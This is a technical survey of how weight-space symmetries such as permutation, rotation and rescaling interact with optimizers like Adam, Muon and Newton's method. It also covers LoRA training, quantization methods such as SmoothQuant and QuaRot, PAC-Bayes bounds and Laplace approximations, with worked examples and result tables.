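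*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) suggests why weights that aren't scale-invariant can still approach an equilibrium norm. Random updates with zero mean are perpendicular to the weights on average, so they increase the weights' norm, as the gradients of scale-invariant weights do. But without scale invariance, the norm also affects the function the network computes. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) argues that the equilibrium then prevents matrices from learning a suitable scale, and adds separate trainable factors so that the scale can be learned.

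The same balance explains a rise in gradient size late in training. When the learning rate falls and λ stays fixed, the equilibrium norm falls too, and weights with a smaller norm have larger gradients. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) identifies this interaction and proposes lowering the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that the analysis strictly covers only layers directly before a normalisation layer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) applies the same scaling to a model with about 932 million parameters. The weight norm settled at a roughly constant value instead of shrinking steadily, and the model trained faster.

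Wen and colleagues replace the indirect control with Hyperball, a method that fixes the norm of each attention and feed-forward matrix and the length of its updates, so the learning rate directly sets how far the matrix turns. They combined it with Muon, an optimizer that equalises the singular values of each update. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more training tokens to match the loss of this combination, and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay.

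In *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026), fixing the weight norm eventually beat weight decay with a cosine learning rate schedule, but ended with a much higher loss than weight decay when the learning rate stayed constant for most of training. During the constant phase, the norm grew in the run with weight decay, which lowered its effective learning rate, while the fixed norm kept the effective rate at its peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats the effective learning rate and the steady-state norm as the settings to tune, and derives the nominal learning rate and weight decay from them.

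## Rotated weight matrices and the choice of optimizer

Rotation symmetries preserve distances in weight space, so two networks that initially differ only by such a rotation remain rotated copies of each other under gradient descent. Under Adam they generally don't, so the function a network learns can depend on a rotation that didn't change its initial outputs.

### Query-key products and LoRA

In an attention head, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn the vector xᵢ at position i into a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xᵢ. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions i and j is

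(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

The scores depend on the two matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K. If R is orthogonal, replacing W_Q by RW_Q and W_K by RW_K preserves this product:

(RW_Q)ᵀ(RW_K) = W_Qᵀ RᵀR W_K = W_QᵀW_K.

Training the product directly would remove the symmetry. But *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that the product's rank cannot exceed the head dimension. The training method would have to enforce this limit or accept a different class of models. The product also has many more entries than its two factors. With input vectors of length 4,096 and a head dimension of 128, it has 16.8 million entries, while the factors together have about 1 million.

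The two factors of LoRA's correction BA have the same symmetry. For any orthogonal R,

(BR)(RᵀA) = BA.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) groups the query and key coordinates into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. The attention scores then depend on the products W_QᵀS(τ)W_K, where S(τ) is the turn for two positions a distance τ apart, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes. R must therefore also commute with these turns, so only separate rotations within the pairs remain. For a head dimension of 128, this reduces the number of free angles from 8,128 to 64. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) derives the remaining symmetry group, and according to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the remaining rotations are too few to help much with quantization. The value and output matrices keep the full rotation symmetry because RoPE does not act between them. In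 grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one rotation, as Shirodkar shows.

Without RoPE, any invertible matrix can replace R if the queries are multiplied by its inverse transpose. The attention scores stay the same, but the angles between keys can change. KeyDiff uses the cosine similarity of keys to decide which ones to drop from memory, so it can drop different keys in two equivalent models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proposes comparing keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores, which gives the same result for both models. Rotations would not cause this problem because they preserve cosines.

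### Squaring each entry of the gradient

Adam divides each entry of the averaged gradient by the square root of an average of that entry's squares. The order of squaring and rotating generally matters. For example, squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5).

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a small example of how rotating the weights can affect training. The model is the dot product u·v of two trainable vectors, and the loss is half its square. At u = v = (1, 0), both gradients are (1, 0). An Adam step of 0.1 moves both vectors to (0.9, 0), so the product falls from 1 to 0.81. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives u = v = (0.71, 0.71), which has the same product. Both entries of each gradient are then nonzero, so Adam moves every entry of u and v by 0.1, and the product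 falls to 0.74. Gradient descent with the same step size gives 0.81 from both starting points.

Reordering the entries commutes with squaring them, as in the proof for permutations, and squaring removes any change of sign. Adam is therefore equivariant under signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs, but not under other rotations.

Other experiments have rotated the coordinates in which Adam works. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that random rotations of the whole parameter space made Adam train transformers worse but barely affected ResNets. Xie and colleagues found that rotation significantly reduced performance for a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. These experiments rewrite the loss in new coordinates, so they suggest that the usual coordinates suit Adam unusually well. A rotation symmetry instead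 moves the weights to another point on the same loss function, which need not be a worse place to start.

### A criterion for update rules

Suppose that the two factors are U and V and that the loss depends only on UVᵀ. Rotating both factors from the right, to UR and VR, turns the gradient G of either factor into GR. An update rule Φ that uses only the current gradient is equivariant if Φ(GR) = Φ(G)R for every orthogonal R. Singh shows, following a 2021 result by Villar and colleagues, that this holds exactly when

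Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. The matrix GGᵀ contains the dot products between the rows of G, which a rotation preserves. Any rule of this form is therefore equivariant.

The converse also holds. A reflection that keeps every row of G fixed and reverses all perpendicular directions leaves G unchanged, so it must leave the update unchanged too. Each row of the update must then be a linear combination of the rows of G. The coefficients can depend only on the dot products between those rows, because any two gradients whose rows have the same dot products are rotations of each other.

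For gradient descent, H is a constant. For Muon without momentum, H is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), up to the step size, when this inverse exists, so all singular values of the update are equal. Momentum preserves the symmetry because an average of past gradients rotates with them. Applying the same nonlinear function to every entry of G always breaks the symmetry.

Many update rules take the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, but they measure length differently. Such a rule is equivariant if rotating a matrix from the right never changes the matrix's length. Gradient descent uses the square root of the sum of squared entries, and Muon uses the largest singular value. Rotations preserve both. Adam without its running averages uses the largest absolute entry, which rotations can change. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45° reduces it from 1 to 0.71.

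### Recovering a low-rank matrix

When many solutions fit the training data, the optimizer determines which one the network reaches. Singh tested this by generating a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 and giving each optimizer 462 random linear measurements of it. That is about twice the number needed to specify a rank-3 matrix, but far fewer than the matrix's 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements. The model was a product UVᵀ of two 40 × 40 factors, which started at very small random values and were trained without weight decay.

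The test included nine optimizers. Scalar-Adam is Adam with a single average of squared gradients shared by all weights. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices computed from past gradients. Signum and Lion use only the signs of averaged gradients, while RMSProp and Adafactor, like Adam, scale individual gradient entries. The table shows averages over three runs that fit the measurements. The error is the distance from the true matrix divided by that matrix's norm, and the effective rank measures how widely the singular values are spread.

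| Optimizer | Equivariant under rotation | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups do not overlap, even in individual runs. But Singh chose each learning rate to give the lowest error on the same three problems. At the learning rate where Muon fitted the measurements fastest, its error was 0.91, worse than Adam's.

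The loss of symmetry explains only part of Adam's larger error. From a small initialization, gradient descent enlarges each singular direction at a rate proportional to its current size, so it fits the largest directions first. Adam weakens this tendency by taking relatively large steps in coordinates with small gradients. To separate the two effects, Singh gave all entries in a row of U or V the same denominator but let rows differ. This restores equivariance because a rotation preserves the length of each row. The error fell from 0.570 to 0.461, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam, so Singh attributes about 30% of the gap to the broken symmetry. That share is uncertain because sharing a denominator also equalizes the step sizes within each row.

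In a more direct test on twelve recovery problems, Singh changed only the starting rotation, comparing signed permutations with general rotations that moved the weights about equally far. After a signed permutation, Adam found the same matrix up to rounding error. After a general rotation, the matrix it found differed by 33% on average, although both matrices fitted the measurements. Gradient descent and scalar-Adam found the same matrix in every case.

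The rotations did not increase Adam's mean error, which changed by −0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.017 across the problems. The random starting weights had no preferred direction, so no rotation could be better or worse for Adam on average. Rotation affects which solution Adam finds, but it can't explain why Adam's average error is higher than that of gradient descent.

### Equivariant methods that recover badly

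Equivariance does not guarantee a low error. Singh built an equivariant method that divides each factor's gradient by a matrix computed from the other factor. Its error was 0.61, higher than Adam's. Shampoo, with its damping constant fixed, did worse than Adam at four of five larger matrix sizes.

Equivariance isn't necessary for recovering the matrix either. Signum, which isn't equivariant, recovered it almost exactly at all five larger sizes when run for 40,000 steps instead of 20,000 with a slowly falling learning rate. It succeeded only with large steps and a target of exactly low rank.

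Muon's advantage also depends on the target. Muon grows small singular values as fast as large ones, which helps if the target has only three singular values. When Singh added many small ones to the target, gradient descent began to do better than Muon once they made up about 4% of the sum of the target's squared singular values.

Neither Adam nor gradient descent was consistently more accurate on real data. Singh trained factored models to fill in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. At the smallest learning rate in the main comparison, Adam's fitted matrices differed from those of gradient descent by 5–18%, while scalar-Adam's differed by less than 0.1%. When each method used its best learning rate, the difference in error on the missing entries ranged from 11.0% in Adam's favour to 7.6% in gradient descent's.

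### Rotated copies of transformers and adapters

Singh then trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start. One copy in each pair had a random rotation applied to the query and key matrices of each head. Singh trained both copies on the same data in the same order. To control for rounding error, Singh also trained a pair whose weights differed only by random changes of about 10⁻⁷.

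The main test used a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 47. After one Adam step, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by 0.36%, about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pair. After 1,500 steps, the rotated pair's products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. Since rotations preserve this product, the two copies had learned different attention scores. Under gradient descent with momentum and under scalar-Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error.

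The Muon pair's outputs also ended far apart, differing by 85%. But the outputs of its control pair differed by 87%, so growing rounding errors caused the Muon pair to diverge. These errors can also separate permuted copies.

The two copies trained with Adam had validation accuracies within 0.23 percentage points of each other, but their separation made them slightly harder to average. In another experiment, on text, averaging Adam's copies after undoing the rotation as well as possible raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with 1.72 nats for networks with independent random starts. Rotated copies of the pretrained GPT-2-small model could be fine-tuned and then averaged without hurting performance.

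These tests rotated only queries and keys in models without RoPE. In a model with RoPE, a corresponding test would either rotate queries and keys within pairs of dimensions, which is a smaller family of rotations, or rotate the value and output matrices.

LoRA adapters separated even faster. LoRA usually starts with B = 0, so the correction BA is zero however A is rotated. After one Adam step, the corrections in a rotated pair were 79% apart. For gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon, the difference after one step was at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the end of fine-tuning with Adam, the corrections were 97% apart on modular addition and 28% apart on text. The losses of the Adam pair on text were still within 0.0008 nats of each other, so the two adapters changed the model differently but worked about equally well.

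### Adam's dependence on scale

Adam is less sensitive to rescaling than gradient descent, though it still isn't equivariant. The two-weight network f(x) = a ReLU(wx) with target 2 shows the difference. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the learning rate, here 0.01.

| Start (w, a) | Output after a gradient step of 0.01 | Weights after an Adam step of 0.01 | Output after the Adam step |
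|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0201 | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.0201 |
| (10, 0.1) | 2.0002 | (10.01, 0.11) | 1.1011 |

The second network would remain a rescaled copy of the first only if its large weight moved by 0.1 and its small weight by 0.001, but Adam moves both by 0.01.

For small steps, the output changes in proportion to w² + a² under gradient descent and to |w| + |a| under Adam. Rescaling the balanced network by c multiplies the first sum by (c² + 1/c²)/2 and the second by (c + 1/c)/2. With c = 10, these factors are about 50 and 5.

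Muon similarly depends on the scale of a whole matrix. Rescaling multiplies the matrix's gradient by a constant, which Muon removes when it equalises the singular values. The step therefore has the same size at every scale, although it would have to grow or shrink with the matrix for rescaling to leave training unchanged. In the two-weight network, where each matrix is a single number, Muon's first step is the same as Adam's if both use the same step size.

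### Making LoRA training independent of its factors

The scale problem matters for LoRA because one factor starts at zero and the other at random values. Yen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Done RITE*, observed that in ordinary training one factor often changes substantially while the other barely moves. They propose an optimizer, LoRA-RITE, whose effect on BA stays the same when B and A are replaced by BM and M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, including rotations and rescalings. Shampoo is equivariant under rotations but does not meet this stricter requirement.

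Yen and colleagues show that scaling each weight's step separately cannot achieve this, so LoRA-RITE uses small matrices with as many rows as the adapter's rank r. To update B, it writes A = SU, where the rows of U are perpendicular and have length 1, and S is an r × r matrix that contains the scale. If G is the gradient with respect to the product BA, then the gradient for B is GAᵀ = GUᵀSᵀ. Removing Sᵀ leaves N = GUᵀ, which no longer depends on the scale of A. Without momentum, the update is

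δB = −η N(NᵀN)^(−1/2) S⁻¹.

Multiplying by A cancels S, so the contribution to the product is

δB A = −η N(NᵀN)^(−1/2) U.

Choosing a different set of perpendicular rows for the same space rotates N and U together, and the rotations cancel. The update for A works the same way. If S has no inverse, as when a factor starts at zero, LoRA-RITE uses a pseudo-inverse. Because U changes during training, the method must also convert its old running averages to the new U before adding to them.

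The table shows results for fine-tuning two of Google's Gemma models. The averages cover four benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Lamb optimizer scales each matrix's update according to that matrix's norm, which makes it independent of a single scale factor but not of general changes M.

| Model and test | Adam | Lamb | LoRA-RITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, average | 54.33 | 57.18 | 58.81 |
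| Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 24.26 | 26.76 | 30.10 |
| Gemma-7B, average | 68.71 | 74.69 | 76.91 |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 48.37 | 50.64 | 55.50 |

Each training step took about 8% longer with LoRA-RITE than with Adam on the smaller model and 5% longer on the larger one. Yen and colleagues take LoRA-RITE's lead over Lamb as a sign that the full invariance matters. However, Lamb's improvement over Adam on the four-benchmark averages was 64% and 73% of LoRA-RITE's, so handling a single scale factor may account for most of the benefit. The optimizers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance.

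*AltLoRA* (2025) similarly keeps both its gradient and its momentum independent of the factorisation. *PoLoRA* (2026) shows that LoRA-RITE and two newer Muon-based methods give the same update if their running averages are removed. But invariance does not always improve results. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) introduces another invariant method, sMuon. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, sMuon solved 51.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and AdamW solved 54.9%. Applying Muon to each factor separately, which is equivariant under rotation but not rescaling, gave 20.1%.

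### Newton's method and damping

Newton's method is equivariant under every invertible linear symmetry, including rescaling. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian and moves from θ to θ − H⁻¹g. By the transformation laws for the gradient and the Hessian, the step at Tθ is

H(Tθ)⁻¹ ∇L(Tθ) = (T H⁻¹ Tᵀ)(T⁻ᵀ g) = T H⁻¹ g,

which is the transformed version of the original step. In the two-weight network, Newton's method moves (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (10, 0.1) to (20, 0.2). Both networks overshoot the target of 2 and output 4, but they remain equivalent.

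This fails at a minimum with a rotation or rescaling symmetry, because the Hessian has no inverse there. Every point on the minimum's orbit is also a minimum, so the gradient stays zero along the orbit and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Close to the minimum, the inverse can be very large. Practical versions therefore use damping, which replaces H with H + λI for some positive λ.

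Damping preserves equivariance under rotations, since T(λI)Tᵀ = λI when T is orthogonal, but it breaks equivariance under rescaling. With λ = 1, one step from (1, 1) changes the output of the two-weight network to 2.25, while one step from (10, 0.1) changes it to 2.01.

The table shows which optimizers keep two equivalent networks equivalent throughout training, assuming exact arithmetic and the same data in the same order.

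| Optimizer | Permutation | Rotation | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam | Yes | Only signed permutations | No, but less sensitive than gradient descent |
| Muon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newton's method without damping | Yes | Yes, while the Hessian is invertible | Yes, while the Hessian is invertible |
| Newton's method with damping λI | Yes | Yes | No |

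## Noise and rounding errors in rescaled weights

Random noise in the weights can disturb one ReLU network far more than it disturbs a rescaled copy that computes the same function. This can happen when the noise has the same size in every weight, but not when its size is proportional to that of each weight. Rounding the weights to save memory can resemble either kind of noise, depending on the number format.

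### Noise of the same size in every weight

Consider a neuron that contributes a ReLU(w·x) to the output, and suppose that it is switched on, so z = w·x is positive. (A bias counts as a weight on a constant input of 1.) If a changes by δa and w by δw, the output changes to first order by

z δa + a (δw·x).

Suppose that the errors in all weights are independent and Gaussian with variance s². The two terms then have variances s²z² and s²a²‖x‖², and the variance of the output is

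s²(a²‖x‖² + z²).

Rescaling the neuron by c multiplies z by c and divides a by c, which gives

s²(a²‖x‖²/c² + c²z²).

The first term grows without limit as c approaches zero, and the second as c approaches infinity. Their product does not depend on c, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at c² = |a|‖x‖/z. The lowest variance that rescaling can achieve is therefore 2s²‖x‖|a|z, where |a|z is the size of the neuron's output.

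The table applies the formula to the two-weight network at x = 1. In the last column, each weight's noise has a standard deviation of r times the size of that weight.

| Weights (w, a) | Variance with absolute noise | Variance with relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2s² | 2r² |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25s² | 2r² |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01s² | 2r² |
| (0.1, 10) | 100.01s² | 2r² |

With s = 0.01, the output of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.014 at (1, 1) and 0.10 at (10, 0.1). The factor multiplying s² in the output variance is w² + a², which is also the trace of the Hessian when the network fits its target exactly. In that case, the noise raises the loss on average by half the output variance, so a sharper copy is also more sensitive to noise.

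With several inputs, the best scale depends on x, since z depends on the angle between w and x. If the d inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the noise variance averaged over x is smallest when ‖w‖ = √d |a|. A typical incoming weight is then as large as the outgoing one. This ‖w‖ is larger than at zero imbalance, where ‖w‖ = |a|, because noise enters through d incoming weights but only one outgoing weight.

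### Noise proportional to each weight

If every weight has an error with standard deviation r|θᵢ|, the variance of the output is

r²a²(w₁²x₁² + … + w_d²x_d² + z²).

Every term contains the square of a times the square of an incoming weight or of z, so the factor c cancels. The result holds exactly, not just to first order, for networks of any depth. Relative noise multiplies each weight by a random factor and rescaling multiplies it by a fixed one, and the order doesn't matter. If both networks receive the same random factors, they therefore remain rescaled copies of each other.

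Rotation has the opposite effects to rescaling. It changes the effect of relative noise. For example, relative noise on the vector (1, 0) changes only the first entry, but after the vector is rotated by 45°, the noise changes both entries independently. Rotation does not change the effect of absolute Gaussian noise, as the orthogonality test showed. Reordering the neurons does not change the effect of either kind of noise.

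### Floating-point and integer rounding

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, so its rounding error is at most a fixed fraction of its size. Floating-point rounding therefore resembles relative noise. The fraction is about 0.4% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. If c is a power of two, rescaling changes only the exponents, and the rounded networks remain exactly equivalent. For other values of c, the individual errors change but the limit on their relative size does not. Extreme rescaling can still push weights out of the format's range. In half precision, another 16-bit format, numbers above about 65,500 overflow and those below about 0.00006 lose digits.

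Integer formats use an evenly spaced grid. As Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) explain in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, rounding to a grid with step Δ causes an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 unless the weight lies beyond the end of the grid. If the errors are spread evenly over this interval, their variance is Δ²/12 whatever the size of the weight, so the noise is absolute. But the step usually depends on the largest weight. With one symmetric 8-bit grid for a whole matrix, it is typically the largest absolute weight divided by 127. Multiplying the whole matrix by c then multiplies the step by c, so all weights round to the same integers. Giving each neuron its own factor changes the rounding because it changes the weights' relative sizes.

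For example, suppose two hidden neurons have incoming weights (7, 0.4) and outgoing weights (0.4, 7), and each weight is rounded to a step size times an integer from −7 to 7. At x = 1, the output before rounding is 5.6. If each matrix has a single step size, set by its largest weight, both steps are 1 and each 0.4 rounds to zero. Each neuron then has a zero weight, so the output falls to 0. Rescaling the neurons can make all four weights equal to √2.8, or about 1.67. Rounding then causes no error, because every weight equals the largest in its matrix, and the output stays at 5.6.

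A per-channel grid uses a separate step size for each neuron's incoming weights. Rescaling a neuron then scales its rounded incoming weights by the same factor, but its outgoing weights still share a grid with those of other neurons, so per-channel grids remove only part of the dependence on rescaling. In the example, the incoming 0.4 is not rounded to zero, but the outgoing 0.4 still is, and the output is 2.8. Block-wise formats also remove only part of the dependence, and their rounding is affected by the order of the neurons as well.

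### Equalising ranges before rounding

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) used rescaling to prepare trained networks for 8-bit rounding. Its main example is MobileNetV2, a small image classifier in which some layers have only a few weights per channel and the range of weights differs greatly between channels. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128, a shared 8-bit grid has a step of about 1, and a channel whose weights all lie between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero.

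Let r₁ be the range of a neuron's incoming weights and r₂ the range of its outgoing weights. The method multiplies the incoming weights and bias by √(r₂/r₁) and divides the outgoing weights by the same factor, so both ranges become √(r₁r₂). To derive this rule, Nagel and colleagues define a channel's precision as its range divided by the range of the whole matrix. They then multiply each neuron's incoming precision by its outgoing precision and maximise the sum of these products over all neurons. In a deep network, they apply the rule to each pair of neighbouring layers in turn and repeat until the ranges converge.

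MobileNetV2 uses ReLU6, which caps values at 6 and so does not allow plain rescaling. Replacing it with ReLU before rescaling hardly affected accuracy. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

| Version of MobileNetV2 | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72% | 0.12% |
| ReLU6 replaced with ReLU | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| Ranges also equalised | 71.70% | 69.91% |
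| Large biases also absorbed into the next layer | 71.57% | 70.92% |
| Original with per-channel grids | 71.72% | 70.65% |

Equalising the ranges raised the 8-bit accuracy from chance level to within two points of full precision, without changing the full-precision accuracy. The number of bits a network needs therefore depends on the scale of its weights as well as the function it computes, so measures of simplicity based on rounding or description length need a fixed scale.

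Absorbing the biases helped because the activations (the values passed between layers) were rounded too. Equalisation enlarges some biases, which can widen the range of the activations. The absorption step only approximately preserves the network's function, which explains the small loss of accuracy at full precision.

Accuracy also improved without rescaling. Rounding errors stay fixed once the weights are rounded, so they can shift a neuron's average output instead of cancelling out. Correcting these shifts alone raised the original network's 8-bit accuracy to 52.02%. Clipping all weights to the range from −15 to 15 and correcting the shifts raised it to 70.43%, although clipping changes the function the network computes.

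Networks with more even ranges gain less from rescaling. ResNet-18 has a full-precision accuracy of 69.7%. The complete method, which also corrects shifts, raised its 8-bit accuracy from 69.2% to 69.7%. With 6 bits, the method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.3%, but per-channel grids reached 67.5%.

### Scaling and rotating language models

In large language models, the activations are harder to round than the weights. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *SmoothQuant* that a few activation channels contain values about 100 times as large as most others, and that these channels are the same for every token. In OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, rounding the activations to 8 bits with one step size per activation matrix reduced average accuracy on four benchmarks from 69.5% to 33.1%. Using a separate step size for each channel kept it at 69.4%. But integer hardware cannot do this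 efficiently, because a matrix product sums over channels, and the terms of each sum would then have different step sizes.

SmoothQuant gets a similar effect by dividing activation channel j by a factor sⱼ and multiplying the weights that read this channel by sⱼ. Usually the division can be built into the parameters of the preceding layer, such as the gain of a normalisation layer, so the change is a weight symmetry. The factor is

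sⱼ = (largest activation in channel j)^α / (largest weight that reads it)^(1−α).

With α = ½, the largest activation and the largest weight become equal, as the two weight ranges do in the method of Nagel and colleagues. This value worked well for most models, but GLM-130B, whose activations have more outliers, needed α = 0.75. Removing all the outliers from the activations damaged accuracy again, because the weights then had outliers. With a suitable α, Xiao and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy at 8 bits, even for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

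Rotation can reduce the outliers instead of moving them, as *DFRot* (2024) points out. Suppose we round the entries of the vector (7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) to integer multiples of a step, using integers from −7 to 7. The largest entry determines the step, which is 1 here. The three small entries become zero, and the error has length 0.69. One possible rotation turns the vector into (4.1, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3). The largest entry is now smaller, so the step falls to 0.59 and the length of the error falls to 0.37. Rotating back does not change this length.

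*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applies this to whole language models with randomised Hadamard matrices. These are orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same absolute value, so they spread an outlier evenly over all coordinates. QuaRot first folds the gains of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weight matrices, so that RMSNorm commutes with rotation. It can then rotate the entire residual stream by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by the rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse. It also rotates the value and output matrices of each attention head.

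QuaRot cannot build every rotation into the weights. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer prevents this for the rotation before the down matrix, and rotary position embedding prevents it for the rotations of queries and keys. QuaRot performs these rotations while the model runs, so they change the architecture and are not weight symmetries.

At full precision, none of these changes affects the outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues rounded the weights, activations and stored keys and values of LLaMA2-70B to 4 bits, which raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 by at most 0.47. The rounded model kept 99% of the original accuracy on tasks it had not been fine-tuned for. At 6 and 8 bits, plain rounding to the nearest integer caused no loss.

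Rotations that preserve the network's function can still give different rounding errors. QuaRot's random Hadamard matrices worked better than random orthogonal ones. SpinQuant (2024) and OSTQuant (2025) instead train the rotations while keeping them orthogonal, and *DFRot* reports significant improvements from both.

### Noise in generalisation bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use noise in the weights to limit a network's error on new data. They compare a prior P, a distribution over weights chosen before training, with a posterior Q, usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. One common form states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every Q satisfies

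expected error ≤ expected training error + t/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/t,

where both expectations are over weights drawn from Q, t is a positive number chosen in advance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, print t² in the second term, which must be a slip.

Rescaling can affect this bound in two ways. If Q adds noise of fixed size to the weights, the training error under noise depends on the scale, as in the variance formula. If P is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² in every weight, the divergence includes the squared norm of the trained weights divided by 2σ². Rescaling the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the squared norm from 2 to 100.01.

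Making the posterior noise proportional to the weights solves only the first problem. Rouchouse and colleagues give an example in which each weight's standard deviation equals its size. With σ = 1, the divergence is 1 for (1, 1) and 99.01 for (10, 0.1), although both posteriors give the same distribution of functions. With 55,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and the best t for each network, the last two terms of the bound add about 0.6 percentage points to the error for (1, 1) and 3.0 for (10, 0.1).

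The bound holds for every Q, including rescaled versions of Q. Rescaling all weights drawn from Q leaves their functions and errors the same, so the bound also holds with the divergence of the rescaled posterior. Rouchouse and colleagues solve the problem by choosing the rescaling with the smallest divergence. They prove that for a Gaussian prior with mean zero, exactly one set of factors is best, and that adjusting one neuron at a time converges to it. In the example, this rescaling turns the posterior centered at (10, 0.1) back into the one centered at (1, 1).

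Comparing the distributions of the path products and the signs of the weights, which rescaling does not change, would give an even smaller divergence. The signs are necessary because the weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same product but compute ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x). This divergence is hard to compute because products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian and different paths share weights.

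In tests on fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the best rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 1, where they are uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1, to below 1. They were still far from tight, since the MNIST networks had test errors of only about 2–4%.

Even with this method, the procedure as a whole still depends on the scale of the weights. In the MNIST experiments, the posterior was formed by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every trained weight. Adding the same noise to a rescaled network would give a different distribution of functions, and no later rescaling could undo the difference.

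### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation estimates how uncertain a trained network's predictions are. It treats the weights as Gaussian around their trained values, with covariance (C + λI)⁻¹, where C approximates the Hessian and λ is the prior's precision (inverse variance). A common way to choose λ is to maximise an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Rescaling the weights transforms C by the usual law for curvature but leaves λI unchanged. Damping causes the same mismatch in Newton's method.

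Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, solve the two-weight case exactly. For one training example with x = 1 and an output noise variance of 1, the best precision is

λ = ½(√(q² + 4) − q), with q = w² + a².

The variance of the prediction at x = 1 is then q/(q + λ). The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) predict the same value, but the variance is 0.83 at (1, 1), where λ is 0.414, and almost exactly 1 at (10, 0.1), where λ is 0.010.

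Pal and Rai remove the difference by rescaling each network to a standard form, set by a parameter γ, before fitting the Gaussian. At γ = 0 each neuron's incoming weights have norm 1, at γ = 1 its outgoing weights do, and at γ = ½ the two norms are equal. Networks that differ only by rescaling then get the same λ and the same uncertainty. Different values of γ give different answers, so Pal and Rai also choose γ by maximising the marginal likelihood. For values between 0 and 1, the algorithm adjusts the neurons repeatedly. It always converged in their experiments, but the only proof of convergence they cite is from earlier work and covers γ = ½.

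The test used 20 randomly rescaled copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Under the usual method, λ varied between copies by a factor of 4.14, and the probability assigned to one class for the same image varied by up to 0.26. With the standard form, the probabilities agreed to about one part in a million.

The scale of the weights can also affect which of two models gets the higher marginal likelihood. Pal and Rai compared networks with layers of 64 and 128 neurons on CIFAR-10. In standard form, the narrower network had the higher marginal likelihood. When they rescaled the wider network mildly and the narrower one strongly, the standard method gave the wider network the higher marginal likelihood in all 400 comparisons, although neither network's predictions had changed.

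The method can improve uncertainty estimates even without artificial rescaling. The table shows averages over three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| | Standard Laplace | Rescaled to standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Average confidence | 52.6% | 64.3% |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.877 | 0.734 |
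| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.248 | 0.130 |

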